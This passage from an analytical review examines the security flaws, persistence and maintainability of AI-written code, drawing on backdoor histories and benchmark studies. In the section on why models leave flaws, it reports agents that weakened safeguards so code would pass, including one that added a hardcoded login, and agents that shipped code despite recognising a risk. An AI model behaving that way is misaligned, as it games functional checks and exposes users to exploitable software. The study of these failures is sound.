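AI-written code could add to this problem unnoticed. A coding agent that extends an old system has good reason to store time the way the surrounding code does. If that code uses 32 bits, the addition will look consistent to a reviewer and pass every test that uses present-day dates.

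### XZ Utils: a backdoor found within weeks

Most versions of Linux include XZ Utils, a free set of tools for compressing data. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on it. In late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements.

During 2022, several other accounts complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. Many investigators suspect that the same people were behind these accounts and Jia Tan. Jia Tan could change the project's code directly by early 2023 and later published its releases. Nobody has publicly established who used the name.

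Version 5.6.0 of XZ Utils, released on 24 February 2024, contained a backdoor. On some Linux systems, the program administrators use to log in remotely loads part of XZ Utils, so the backdoor would have let whoever held a particular secret key run commands on those machines.

Somebody who read only the project's public code would have missed the backdoor. Most of it was inside files that looked like compression test samples, which people can't read. An essential part was in the packages that Jia Tan released but not in the public code that other developers were following.

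Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the XZ Utils backdoor by accident. While measuring the speed of other software on a test version of Debian Linux, he noticed that logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He also remembered odd warnings from a memory-checking tool. He traced both problems to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the backdoored version was released. Most of the Linux versions that companies rely on had not yet adopted that version.

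Getting the backdoor into a release took more than two years, and Freund found it less than five weeks later. Those five weeks are a poor guide to how long such backdoors go unnoticed, because he found this one while investigating slow logins, and a more efficient backdoor would not have slowed them.

The plan depended on a shortage of attention. Collin needed help, and two years of good work is normally a sound reason to trust somebody. That record also made people less likely to read later changes with suspicion. AI could make this kind of deception take less effort, because a language model can produce many useful contributions under different names, though this is an inference from what the tools can do.

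### InterBase and Juniper: backdoors that lasted years

InterBase was a commercial database from the software company Borland. From about 1994 its code contained a fixed user name and password that gave full access to any InterBase database, and owners could not remove the account by normal means. Borland's programmers had added the account, apparently so that parts of the program could communicate with one another, but it was also a backdoor because anyone who learned the password could use it.

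For about six years, only people with access to Borland's source code for InterBase could have seen the backdoor account in it. Borland published the code in the summer of 2000, and before the end of the year a programmer working on Firebird, a free database based on InterBase, had found the account. The CERT Coordination Center, which warns about security flaws, published an advisory on it in January 2001.

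In this case, outsiders found the backdoor within months of the code being opened to them, after it had stayed hidden for years. Publishing code helps when it brings in somebody who reads it closely, as the Firebird programmers had to do to build on it. The code of OpenSSL and XZ Utils was already public when their flaws were introduced.

Juniper Networks, which makes equipment for company networks, announced in December 2015 that an internal review had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software that ran some of its firewalls. One change let an intruder log in as an administrator with a secret password. Another could let somebody decrypt private traffic passing through the device. The older change dated from 2012, so it had been in the software for about three years.

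Both changes were hard to recognise. The password resembled the text that programmers print when looking for faults. The other change replaced a number used to generate random values for encryption. A reviewer cannot tell whether such a number is safe by looking at it, because the right one and the wrong one both look random. The reviewer would need to know who chose it and why, and that information is not in the code.

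### How the cases compare

| Case | What the code showed | Who could see it | What exposed it | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | A stated length that the program never checked | Anyone | A security review and a fuzzer that examined replies | 2.3 years |
| Two-digit years | Years without a century | Anyone with access to the program | The approach of 2000 | Known for decades, but not everywhere it occurred |
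| XZ Utils | Unreadable test files and an extra step in the released packages | Anyone who examined the packages | Slow logins | 34 days |
| InterBase | A fixed user name and password | Borland staff until 2000, then anyone | Publication of the code | About 6 years |
| Juniper ScreenOS | A disguised password and a changed number | Juniper staff | An internal review | About 3 years |

Checks before release exposed none of these faults. Mehta and Juniper's staff found theirs by reading code, as reviewers do, but later and for a different purpose. Freund was following up a strange measurement and did not suspect the code. This suggests that organisations should keep examining code after release, and that unexplained slowness or unusually large replies deserve investigation even when the program gives the right answers.

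The list leaves out the most successful backdoors, because nobody has found them. The same bias affects estimates of vulnerability lifetimes, but it is probably worse for backdoors, because a person who plants one can study the available detection tools and design around them.

AI-written code may affect defects caused by assumptions more than the other two kinds. Millions of people knew that programs stored years in two digits, so they knew what to search for as the year 2000 approached. When a language model picks a six-digit limit or a 32-bit clock, there may be no programmer who remembers the choice, so the company may not know it has a deadline to plan for.

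## How often does working AI-written code contain security flaws?

In tests from September and October 2026, about 38% of the short functions AI models wrote contained a security flaw, as did 57% of the working features that one of the strongest coding agents added to large programs. Researchers chose tasks where mistakes are likely, so the share of flawed code in everyday work is probably lower.

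In an early test in 2021, Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub's Copilot prompts aimed at known types of weakness, and about 40% of its completions were vulnerable (recounted in Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026, *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*). At the time, Copilot mostly finished code that a programmer had started. Agents can now write a whole program from a description, which people call vibe coding when nobody looks closely at the code. A test of short completions reveals little about the security of programs written this way.

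### Short functions

Veracode, which sells security testing, has repeated the same test since 2025. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each pairing of four programming languages with four types of flaw. In each task, a model completes a function from a comment that describes what the function should do but does not mention security. Every function can be completed safely or unsafely. Veracode then runs its own static analyser on the code, and the model passes if the analyser finds no known vulnerability.

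The four flaw types are SQL injection, weak encryption, cross-site scripting and log injection. In cross-site scripting, a website shows a visitor's text to other people without making it harmless first, so the text can run as a program in their browsers. Log injection lets an attacker write false entries in a program's records.

The average pass rate was 55% in spring 2026 and 56% in July, when the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 68%. In October, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain of the series, to an average of 62%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the best score, at 73%. That is one percentage point, or less than one task in 80, above the 72% that Veracode (2025) reported for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier, although Veracode (2026) gave the previous record as 68%.

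Pass rates differ enormously between types of flaw. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, compares the July and October figures:

| Type of flaw | Pass rate, July 2026 | Pass rate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

These figures do not match the headline pass rate of 62% in October. If each type of flaw still has 20 tasks, the overall rate should equal the average of the four rates, which is 50.4%. Vonk noticed the gap and suggested that Veracode might weight the tasks differently or use more of them for some types. The 62% may also cover only the 18 models in the October round, whose scores do average 62%, while the table may include models from earlier rounds. Veracode had tested more than 150 models by the spring.

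The second explanation fits the numbers well. If the October column combines 150 earlier models with the 18 new ones, the new models would have to score about 43% on cross-site scripting to lift the average from 15% to 18%. The same calculation gives them about 18% for log injection and about 90% for each of the other two types. Those four rates average 60%, close to the headline figure. If this explanation is right, the newest models have improved far more on cross-site scripting than the table suggests, though they are still poor at preventing log injection. The calculation is rough because the July figures are rounded, and Veracode has not confirmed the explanation.

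Veracode has a commercial interest in the results, but its choice of tasks and its way of judging them are bigger limitations. The tasks cover four types of flaw, which don't include missing permission checks like the one in the invoice example. The automatic scanner can also raise false alarms and miss flaws that it has no pattern for. Nearly all the code is valid, but Veracode doesn't report whether it does what the comment describes. So the 62% is the share of functions in which one scanner found no flaws, and some of those functions may not work.

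Scanners other than Veracode's give broadly similar results. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write Python code for 26 prompts covering nine types of weakness, then checked it with the analysers CodeQL and Bandit. The analysers flagged nothing in 54% of first drafts from Opus 4.8, the best of the four, and 31% from Haiku 4.5, the worst. Newer models were not always safer, as Sonnet 5 scored 35% and its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, scored 47%. These prompts also target known weaknesses, and Surikov did not test whether the code worked.

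### Features in real programs

A function that does nothing has no security flaws, so a fair test must also check that the code works. Some academic tests use separate checks for functionality and security. BaxBench, from 2025, does this for the server side of web applications, and its security checks include expert-designed attacks.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, took the same approach to features in existing programs. Their test, SusVibes, has 186 tasks. To build each one, the researchers found a commit that fixed a vulnerability in an open-source Python project, went back to the version before the fix, and removed the feature that contained the flaw. They then asked an agent to write the feature again from a description that didn't mention the security risk.

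The project's own tests then show whether the new code works, and the tests that programmers added with the repair show whether it is secure. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the old, vulnerable version passed the project's tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired version passed both. They also read every security test and rewrote those that would have rejected a different but equally safe solution. A typical task is much bigger than one of Veracode's, with reference solutions averaging 175 lines in programs averaging 236,000 lines.

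One task was to write the function that Django, a toolkit for building websites, uses to check passwords. An agent's version gave the right answers, but it returned immediately when an account had no usable password. The secure version takes as long as an ordinary check in that case, so that an attacker can't work out which usernames exist by timing the responses. Tests that only check whether the right people can log in would not reveal this flaw.

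In the original study, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working features most often, in 57.0% of tasks, but its features were both working and secure in 11.8% of tasks. Endor Labs has since run commercial agents on an extended version of SusVibes for its *Agent Security League*. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reported the highest scores yet in September.

| Agent and model | Date of result | Works | Works and is secure | Flawed share of working features |
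|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 2025 | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 86% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 87% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

Until March 2026, agents were getting much better at making features work but no better at making them secure. The share of their code that was secure then more than tripled in six months, a far bigger change than any in Veracode's series.

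Some of that gain may come from memory, because the repairs behind these tasks are public and a model could have seen them in training. Compagna (2026) found in *Recall, not reasoning* that some earlier scores were inflated because agents had recalled published repairs or found traces of them in the files they were given, and Endor Labs re-evaluated those results. Small differences in the table also mean little. When Endor Labs repeated the test of SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, it got 55.3% and 7.8% instead of 57.0% and 11.8%. Like Veracode, Endor Labs sells security products.

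### Applications on the public internet

Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the commits and 90% of the lines, using the marks left by two popular tools, Claude Code and Lovable. They found 9,041, nearly all of them web applications. Of the web applications, 984 were live on the internet, and the researchers audited a random 200 of those.

Four separate AI audits of each application produced 11,150 reports in total. Removing duplicates and flaws that AI had not introduced left 2,125 candidates. Another agent then examined the code behind each candidate and tried to trigger the flaw harmlessly on the live site, which cut the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers checked those by hand and accepted the 1,186 that both judged exploitable. Two outside experts independently examined 20 applications for flaws the audits had missed and found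 none.

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability. The median vulnerable application had six, and about two-thirds of all the flaws had high or critical severity. The most common flaw, a missing or incomplete check on who may see or do something, affected 64% of the applications. One healthcare provider's site exposed a large amount of customer information this way.

The 91% counts applications with at least one flaw, while Veracode's 38% counts functions, so the two are not comparable. An application with 240 functions, each with an independent 1% chance of containing a flaw, would also have a 91% chance of containing at least one. Flaws per line are easier to interpret, and the audit found 0.41 per 1,000 lines, or about one in every 2,400 lines. Small applications had fewer flaws in total but more per line.

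Deng and colleagues did not test whether the 200 audited applications worked. All were live, which suggests that they worked well enough for their owners. By that loose standard, 9% worked and had no flaw that the audit found. Half of the 9,041 applications took less than about eight days from first commit to last. The result applies to web applications that people built quickly and mostly without review. Professional teams that review their code could do much better.

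### Flaws in the public record

An audit finds flaws that attackers may never use. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a dashboard, instead tracks reported and fixed flaws. Its founder, Hanqing Zhao, explained the method in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

When an open-source project announces that it has fixed a vulnerability, such as a missing permission check, the researchers trace the fix back to the commit that introduced the flaw, as the studies of vulnerability lifetimes did. If that commit carries an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author credit, they flag the case. AI agents then study the project's history to judge whether the AI-written code caused the vulnerability.

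The researchers counted 6 such CVE records in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The dashboard's total from May 2025 to 24 March 2026 is 78, of which 43 are of high or critical severity.

The true number of vulnerabilities introduced by AI-written code is almost certainly higher than the number detected, because much of this code carries no signature and some developers remove the signatures that tools leave. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent whose developers rely heavily on vibe coding, has had more than 300 security advisories, but the researchers could confirm an AI origin for only about 20. Of the 46,831 advisories they scanned, only 24% had a fix they could trace. Many vulnerabilities also never receive a public identifier. Zhao estimates that the real total in open-source software is five to ten times what the project detects, or roughly 400 to 700 cases.

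Some of the 78 attributions could still be wrong, like many of the links in Iannone and colleagues' data, so 78 is a lower bound only if most of the attributions are correct.

Calculating a flaw rate from the count would also require knowing how much AI-written code people had searched for flaws. The 78 cases are about 0.7% of the roughly 11,000 advisories with a known fix, while Claude Code alone accounted for more than 4% of public commits on GitHub in one month of early 2026. These figures don't show that AI-written code is unusually safe, because many of the advisories concern code from before coding agents existed, and most flaws in code that is only months old are still hidden.

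The total could have risen from 6 to 35 without AI-written code getting worse, because agents were writing more code every month and more of it was old enough for somebody to have found its flaws. One busy project can also noticeably change the total. OpenClaw accounts for five of the ten newest entries on the dashboard.

### Why models leave flaws in working code

One proposed cause is training data. Veracode argues that public code is full of old, insecure patterns and that models reproduce the most common ones. The Java result is consistent with this explanation, because much public Java code predates modern security practice and Java's pass rate was about 30%, compared with roughly 60% for the other three languages.

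Veracode's main example, SQL injection, fits less well. Models avoid it more than 80% of the time, even though, as Veracode points out, many public programs build database commands by joining pieces of text, which makes SQL injection possible. Public code evidently also contains enough warnings and examples of the standard remedy for models to learn to avoid this mistake. Log injection has no equally simple remedy, because the programmer has to follow a visitor's input through several functions to the place where the program records it. How far a model has to trace the input may therefore matter more than how common the bad pattern is.

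Another cause is that people don't ask for security. Deng and colleagues attribute 55% of the flaws in their audit to rules that were necessary for safety but missing from the request. For 70 of the flaws, they restored the program to its condition before the flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same feature again, three times in each of eight set-ups. With a short request from a non-expert, the flaw came back in 26% of runs. This fell to 11% when the request added that the code should be ready for production, even though the request still didn't name the danger. A detailed technical request raised the share to 46%. The agent seems to have followed the detailed instructions more literally and used less judgement.

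More specific security instructions helped much less in SusVibes. The agents there already had a general reminder to consider security. When Zhao and colleagues also told SWE-agent, again with Claude 4 Sonnet, exactly which type of flaw each task was prone to, the share of features that both worked and were secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. This suggests that a lack of security instructions is not the main problem. Deng and colleagues used newer models, which may explain part of the difference. The SusVibes tasks may also be harder to get right even with a warning. For example, a programmer who knows that a password check could leak information still has to realise that the time the check takes can reveal it.

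Training may also contribute to these flaws. Model developers can easily reward code that passes tests, but secure and insecure versions of a feature usually pass the same tests, so this reward doesn't favor the secure version. Veracode proposes this explanation, and it fits the SusVibes results up to March 2026, in which function improved but security did not.

The audit includes 100 similar cases, in which an agent made an error go away by weakening a safeguard. One agent could not get a login service to work, so it added a second way to log in, with a fixed username and password. The application then ran, which is all a functional test would have checked.

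Agents sometimes recognise a security risk and go ahead anyway, so lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the flaws. In Deng and colleagues' repeat runs, the flaw came back 434 times, and in 90 of those the agent had explicitly recognised the risk. It often left a warning or a comment instead of fixing the problem. This supports the idea that agents prioritise a working result, but it doesn't prove that training rewards are responsible. Showing that would require training two copies of a model that differ only in whether security tests count towards the reward.

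The proposed causes have different remedies. Writing a clearer request takes little effort and can more than halve some kinds of flaw. Changing what models learn from, or what training rewards, is up to the companies that build them. The jump in SusVibes scores between March and September suggests that such changes can work, unless memorization explains it.

### Would people have done better?

People write insecure code too, so high flaw rates in AI-written code do not show that it is less secure than the human-written code it replaces. Neither Veracode nor Deng and colleagues had people do the same tasks under the same conditions, so their results can't show which is less secure.

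SusVibes does not show whether AI agents write secure code more or less often than people do. People wrote every one of its features first, and the researchers selected only features whose first versions were insecure. Fable 5.1 produced a secure, working version in 37.4% of these tasks, while the original programmers succeeded in none because of how the tasks were selected. If programmers wrote 1,000 features and got 50 wrong, a test made only from those 50 would give them a score of zero, even though they were right 95% of the time. Other programmers attempting the same 50 would get some of them right, and an agent that got 37% of them right might do better or worse than people on the other 950.

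Deng and colleagues found faulty permission checks in 64% of the vibe-coded applications they audited. The figure was 3.7% in data from OWASP, a foundation that tracks weaknesses in web applications. The researchers warn against comparing the two directly, because the data differ in scope and in how people looked for flaws. Their method, four AI audits followed by attempts to exploit each flaw, would probably find far more flaws than routine scanning in human-written applications too.

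Deng and colleagues describe the wider evidence on AI assistance as mixed. Models often generate vulnerable code, but a developer may catch the flaw before release, so the result depends heavily on who reviews the code and how carefully. A skilled team might produce safer software with an agent than without one, while a beginner using the same agent might publish an application that exposes its customers' data. Without AI, the beginner might not have published anything, which would leave no human-written version for comparison.

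The evidence on flaw rates shows that AI-written code often has serious flaws when the task is risky or nobody reviews the result, but it doesn't show that people would have made fewer mistakes on the same work.

AI would increase risk even if its code had flaws at the same rate as human-written code, because it also increases the amount of code. DX measured a 37% rise in pull requests per engineer. If each pull request had as many flaws as before and reviewers caught the same share, 37% more new flaws would reach users. To keep the number of new flaws constant, each pull request would have to contain about 27% fewer.

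## What happens to AI-written code after it is accepted?

Programmers leave most AI-written code unchanged for at least several months after merging it, and on average they change it no sooner than human-written code in the same projects. About 23% of the problems that static analysers find in AI-written commits are still in the latest version of the program. Long survival is weak evidence of quality, because code can last for bad reasons as well as good ones.

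### Problems that arrive with a commit

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari et al., 2026) searched popular GitHub projects for commits that carry an AI tool's signature. It found 302,579 in 6,299 repositories, from GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin. The study ran static analysers on the versions of each changed file from just before and just after the commit. It counted a warning as an issue introduced by the AI if the warning appeared only in the later version, on a line that the commit had changed.

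The commits introduced 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, patterns that don't break a program but make it harder to understand or change. Another 6.0% were correctness issues, which can make a program fail, and 4.7% were security issues.

A common code smell is handling all errors the same way. In the ArchiveBox project, Claude Code wrote a routine that loads saved data and continues without reporting any errors. Correctness issues are often inconsistencies. In Intel's librealsense project, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, so the script failed when it reached that line. A maintainer added the definition three weeks later.

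About 9.1% of the commits introduced at least one issue. These commits introduced about 18 issues each on average, so the total comes from a small minority of commits, and the typical commit introduced none.

Earlier versions of the paper gave much higher shares for the individual tools, from 17% to 29%, which are incompatible with an overall share of about 9% if both count the same commits. The October 2026 revision gives shares from 7.5% (Copilot) to 14.8% (Gemini), which fit the overall figure because Copilot made 39% of the commits. Liu and colleagues do not explain the change, so their comparisons between tools are less trustworthy than their totals.

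### What AI commits clean up

AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added. An earlier version of the paper by Liu and colleagues counted 449,984 removed and 431,850 added, a difference of 4%. But the commits added more correctness and security issues than they removed, with about 1.5 security issues added for each one removed. The researchers suggest that smells follow simple, repetitive patterns, while the other problems require a deeper understanding of what the program does.

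The counting rules make the AI tools look somewhat better than they are. A new warning counts as introduced only if it is on a line that the commit changed, but any warning that disappears counts as removed. For example, if a commit deletes the only line that uses a variable, the analyser warns that the variable is unused, but this warning doesn't count as introduced because it is on a line the commit didn't change. If a later commit uses the variable again, the warning disappears and counts as removed. This bias could explain a difference as small as 4%. For the same reason, the true ratio for security issues would be, if anything, worse than 1.5.

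The security issues in these counts are often much less serious than vulnerabilities. For example, one of the most common security warnings in the earlier version appears whenever a Python program imports the standard module for running other programs, even though importing it is often harmless.

### How many of the problems remain

Liu and colleagues then looked for each issue in the latest version of its project. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 105,364 were still there, or 22.7%. An earlier version of the paper, in which the overall rate was 24.2%, divided the issues by age:

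| Time since the commit | Issues still present | Remaining issues per 100 AI commits |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 24.8% | 39.9 |
| 3–6 months | 29.3% | 41.2 |
| 6–9 months | 17.9% | 29.7 |
| Over 9 months | 19.2% | 22.2 |

The October revision changed these rates only a little. The lowest is now 19.4%, for issues six to nine months old, and the highest is 28.2%, for those three to six months old.

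The share of issues that remains falls surprisingly little with age. Almost a fifth were left after nine months. If three-quarters disappear within three months and the rest keep disappearing at the same pace, less than 2% should be left by then. Issues apparently either disappear early or tend to stay. This is a rough inference, because each age group contains different issues, from different projects and probably from different versions of the tools.

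A silent error handler in ArchiveBox was removed within hours, after review comments on the pull request. A call that Devin added to another project in December 2024 is still there. It requests results from a search service without a time limit, so the program could wait forever if the service never responds. In the paper's earlier version, security issues lasted longest, with 41.1% still present, but the revised discussion omits this comparison.

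Many of the early disappearances are probably not repairs to accepted code. The study included commits from every branch of a project, and programmers may have revised some of that work before merging it, or never merged it. An issue also counts as gone if somebody deletes or completely rewrites the file. Among issues that reached the main code, the share that remains could therefore be well above 22.7%.

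None of this shows that AI tools leave more debt than people do, because Liu and colleagues didn't compare AI-written commits with human-written ones. They left out a human-written group because it would have included AI-written code that wasn't labeled as such. Earlier research they cite found that smells in human-written code also last a long time.

The counts also leave out AI-written commits with no signature and every problem that an analyser can't detect, such as poor overall design or the missing ownership check in the invoice function.

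### Do programmers replace AI-written lines sooner?

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) compared AI-written code with human-written code. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source repositories that had received pull requests from both AI agents and people. They timed each line from the merge of its pull request until a later commit changed or deleted it. Lines still unchanged on 31 December 2025 were right-censored, meaning that their survival times were known only up to that date. By then, 28.0% of the lines attributed to AI and 34.5% of the human lines had been changed or deleted, with each pull request weighted equally.

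Rahman and colleagues summarise the difference as a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which programmers change AI-attributed lines that have survived so far, divided by the same rate for human lines. A ratio below 1 means the AI-attributed lines last longer. The researchers compared lines only within the same repository, adjusted for the size of the pull request, and found a ratio of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93).

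If programmers change 100 of every 10,000 surviving human lines in a week, a ratio of 0.83 means they change about 83 of every 10,000 surviving AI-attributed lines. If the ratio stays constant, the share of AI-attributed lines still unchanged equals the share of human lines still unchanged, raised to the power 0.83. At the end of the study, 65.5% of human lines were unchanged. Since 0.655 to the power 0.83 is about 0.70, about 30% of AI-attributed lines should have been changed, which is close to the actual 28.0%.

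The result depends on giving every pull request the same weight. When every line counts equally, the ratio is 0.91 (interval 0.69 to 1.20), which is not a significant difference. Rahman and colleagues explain the effect of weighting with an imaginary project of 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and each of the others adds 10 lines that nobody touches again. The share of human code that programmers changed is 91% if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does.

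Weighting every pull request equally works for describing a typical contribution. A company maintaining all the code should care more about results weighted by lines, and by that measure AI-written code could last longer or shorter than human-written code. The uncertainty is large because a few pull requests dominate the data, including one that accounts for 41.6% of Devin's lines.

Even with equal weights, the difference varies with the agent and the code's age. The ratio is 0.75 for Copilot and 0.69 for OpenAI's Codex, but 0.96 for Devin, which is not significantly different from 1. Claude Code and Cursor had too few pull requests for a useful estimate. The overall ratio is 1.01 in the first two weeks and 0.65 after 90 days.

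Merge dates may explain part of this pattern. The median merge date was 18 June 2025 for pull requests from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, and 9 April for human pull requests. If the projects were less active late in the year, newer lines would seem to last longer regardless of who wrote them. When Rahman and colleagues compared only lines merged in the same repository and month, the ratio for these four tools rose to 0.96. That estimate is imprecise because few repositories merged both kinds of pull request in the same month.

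The labels separating agent from human pull requests are also imperfect. In a hand check of 325 agent pull requests, the agent had made substantial changes in 88.9%, but a person had also made some changes in about a quarter of those. Some of the human pull requests may contain undisclosed AI-written code. Mixing the groups would tend to hide a real difference between them. The agents in the study also date from before August 2025, and today's are much more capable.

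The safest conclusion is that programmers did not discard this code unusually quickly. But other researchers have found signs of extra repair work, and Rahman and colleagues cite two such studies. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 3.68% of agent pull requests needed a follow-up fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of human ones. Xia and Miller found that agent-written lines lasted about as long as human-written ones but received more bug fixes.

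### GitClear's churn figures

The idea that AI-written code is disposable comes largely from GitClear, a company that sells tools for measuring programmers' work. In GitClear's report *Coding on Copilot*, Harding and Kloster (2024) measured churn across 153 million changed lines. They define churn as the share of lines reverted or substantially revised within two weeks of being written. Churn rose from 3.3% in 2020 to 4.0% in 2022 and 5.5% in 2023. They projected 7.1% for 2024, about double the 2021 rate.

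Harding and Kloster did not know which of the lines they studied were written by AI. They report a correlation of 0.98 between churn and Copilot use, but they assumed the figures for use: none in 2021, 5–10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023. Anything else that grew quickly over those years would have correlated with churn about as well. They made the projection for 2024 by fitting a curve to four annual figures.

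GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) extended the data to 211 million lines and again reported rising churn. The company later obtained usage records from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, which let it compare developers by how much they used AI. Harding (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*, found that regular users churned 87 lines a week, compared with 9 for non-users. Regular users also produced about 4.2 times as much work, so they churned a little over twice as much for the same output.

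Harding points out that the heavy AI users were also more likely to be senior engineers or to work at start-ups, where people write quickly and change direction often. He also warns that churn has many causes besides bad code. By July 2026, he was saying that churn had most recently risen "only somewhat", according to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026).

Rahman and colleagues used the same two-week window to study code whose origin was known. In that time, programmers changed 9.6% of human-written lines, 12.0% of Devin's, and 8.3% of the other four agents'. These percentages are not comparable with GitClear's, which use a different denominator, but they do not show the large gap between AI and human code that GitClear's churn figures seem to imply.

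Both sets of results could be right, because the studies start counting at different times. GitClear starts when a programmer commits a line, which may be well before review, while Rahman and colleagues start when the project accepts it. Harding thinks that senior developers revise AI-written code heavily before they send it for review. If so, churn would be high before the merge and ordinary afterwards, which would also help explain why many of the issues that Liu and colleagues tracked disappeared early. None of these studies followed the same lines through both periods, so this explanation remains untested.

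### Why old code may still be bad code

If the invoice function is still unchanged two years after its release, a survival study would count it as a success, whether or not it is sound. The function may be almost unused, because few customers want old invoices, so nobody has run into its faults. Or the programmers may know that it is bad but be afraid to change it, because nobody on the team understands it and the tests would not show what a change had broken. A survival study would also have counted the faulty lines behind Heartbleed as a success until somebody fixed them.

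A change to an AI-written line does not by itself show that the line was defective, since people also change good code. Rahman and colleagues classified 38.3% of the commits that altered AI-attributed lines as improvements or new features and 35.6% as bug fixes.

They used these categories to test whether AI-written code lasts only because its defects surface late. If so, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the changes to AI-attributed lines than of the changes to human ones. The shares were 35.6% and 32.5%. Without the commits that the researchers could not classify, the shares were nearly equal, at 39.8% and 38.6%.

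This is mildly reassuring, but the unchanged lines had typically been in use for only about seven months, and vulnerabilities in large projects often take years to surface. The researchers also classified changes by keywords in commit descriptions and did not check the results by hand. When they let keywords match parts of words, the share of changes to AI-attributed code classed as testing or security work rose from 3.9% to 29.7%, mainly because "auth", meant to catch work on logins, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits.

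There is better evidence that some AI-written code lasts because of the files it is in. Adjusting for how recently and how often programmers had changed each file moved the hazard ratio from 0.83 to 0.88, so being in less active files explains about a quarter of the difference. Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code also put 35.6% of their lines in test files, compared with 24.1% for people, and programmers change test files later than other code.

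Rahman and colleagues also tried to predict which files containing AI-attributed changes somebody would later alter. Given one file that was later altered and one that was not, a simple model using only file size and recent history identified the altered file 78% of the time. Models that used the words in the code were right about 70% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. So how long code lasts seems to depend more on how often people change that part of the program than on what the code contains.

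Programmers' fear of changing code is harder to measure. In surveys for DX's *The State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026), developers' ratings of how easily they could understand their code rose 3.8% between the first and second quarters of 2026, but their confidence that a change would not cause a failure fell 6.1%. Programmers who expect a change to break something may avoid changing the code, though DX did not measure whether they do.

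Code can also stay in place through neglect, even when developers aren't afraid to change it. Harding and Kloster argue that copied code tends to stay because understanding it well enough to delete it takes effort, most developers would rather build something new, and managers rarely set aside time for the work. GitClear found that changes to code nobody had touched for over a year have fallen 74% since 2023, according to LeadDev.

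If that 74% refers to a share of all changes, some of the fall comes from growth in the total number of changes. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month to old code and 300 to newer code, so old code gets 25% of them. If AI helps the team make 900 changes a month to newer code, old code's share drops to 10%, even though the team still makes 100 changes a month to it.

A company can distinguish some of these cases in its own code. Records of which functions run would identify the unused ones. A function that runs often is suspicious if programmers keep correcting its results elsewhere in the program, because somebody has evidently noticed a fault and chosen not to change the function itself.

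## Is AI-written code harder to change later?

AI agents are somewhat less likely to succeed when they build on agent-written code than on human-written code, but the first randomised trial with people found no clear difference. Projects also become more complex after their developers adopt an AI coding tool, although complexity only roughly predicts how hard later changes will be.

### People extending other people's code

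The interest on the copied invoice code was the extra hour that every later change took. The most direct way to look for such interest is to time people making a change. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) did this in *Echoes of AI*, using a small Java web application. First, 76 developers added a feature to it, 39 with AI tools and 37 without. Then 75 other developers each received one of the resulting programs at random and were asked to extend it without AI. About 95% of all participants were professionals.

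Developers took a median of 136 minutes to extend AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend the other code. The difference could easily be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. AI assistance could have halved the time or added about a fifth to it. The quality of the extended programs did not differ significantly either.

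The trial was too small to reliably detect anything but a large effect. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second phase, which would have given them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They had 75, which gave them about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The times are also rough. About half of the participants did not finish in one sitting, so the researchers replaced many of the recorded times with participants' own estimates.

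Developers in the first phase worked however they preferred, and the AI group contained more Java beginners. In a second analysis that adjusted for skill, code from regular AI users took the next developer an estimated 12.6% less time to change, with a range from 45% less time to 33% more.

The trial ended in January 2025, before coding agents were common, and one change to a small program can't show how hard a large volume of code is to maintain over several years. One participant, who let AI do as much as possible, added 10,788 lines but no extra features. About 90% of those lines were comments, tests and a ready-made library. Adding that much was unusual, as the median AI user added fewer lines than the median developer without AI.

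### Agents extending human-written and agent-written code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, ran a similar comparison with agents in place of people. They started with 1,377 tasks from real software projects. For each task, they emptied some of the project's functions, leaving only the names and inputs, and had an agent fill them in. They kept the agent's version if it passed the project's existing tests and did not already solve the next task. Then they gave an agent that next task twice, once with the human-written functions and once with the agent-written ones.

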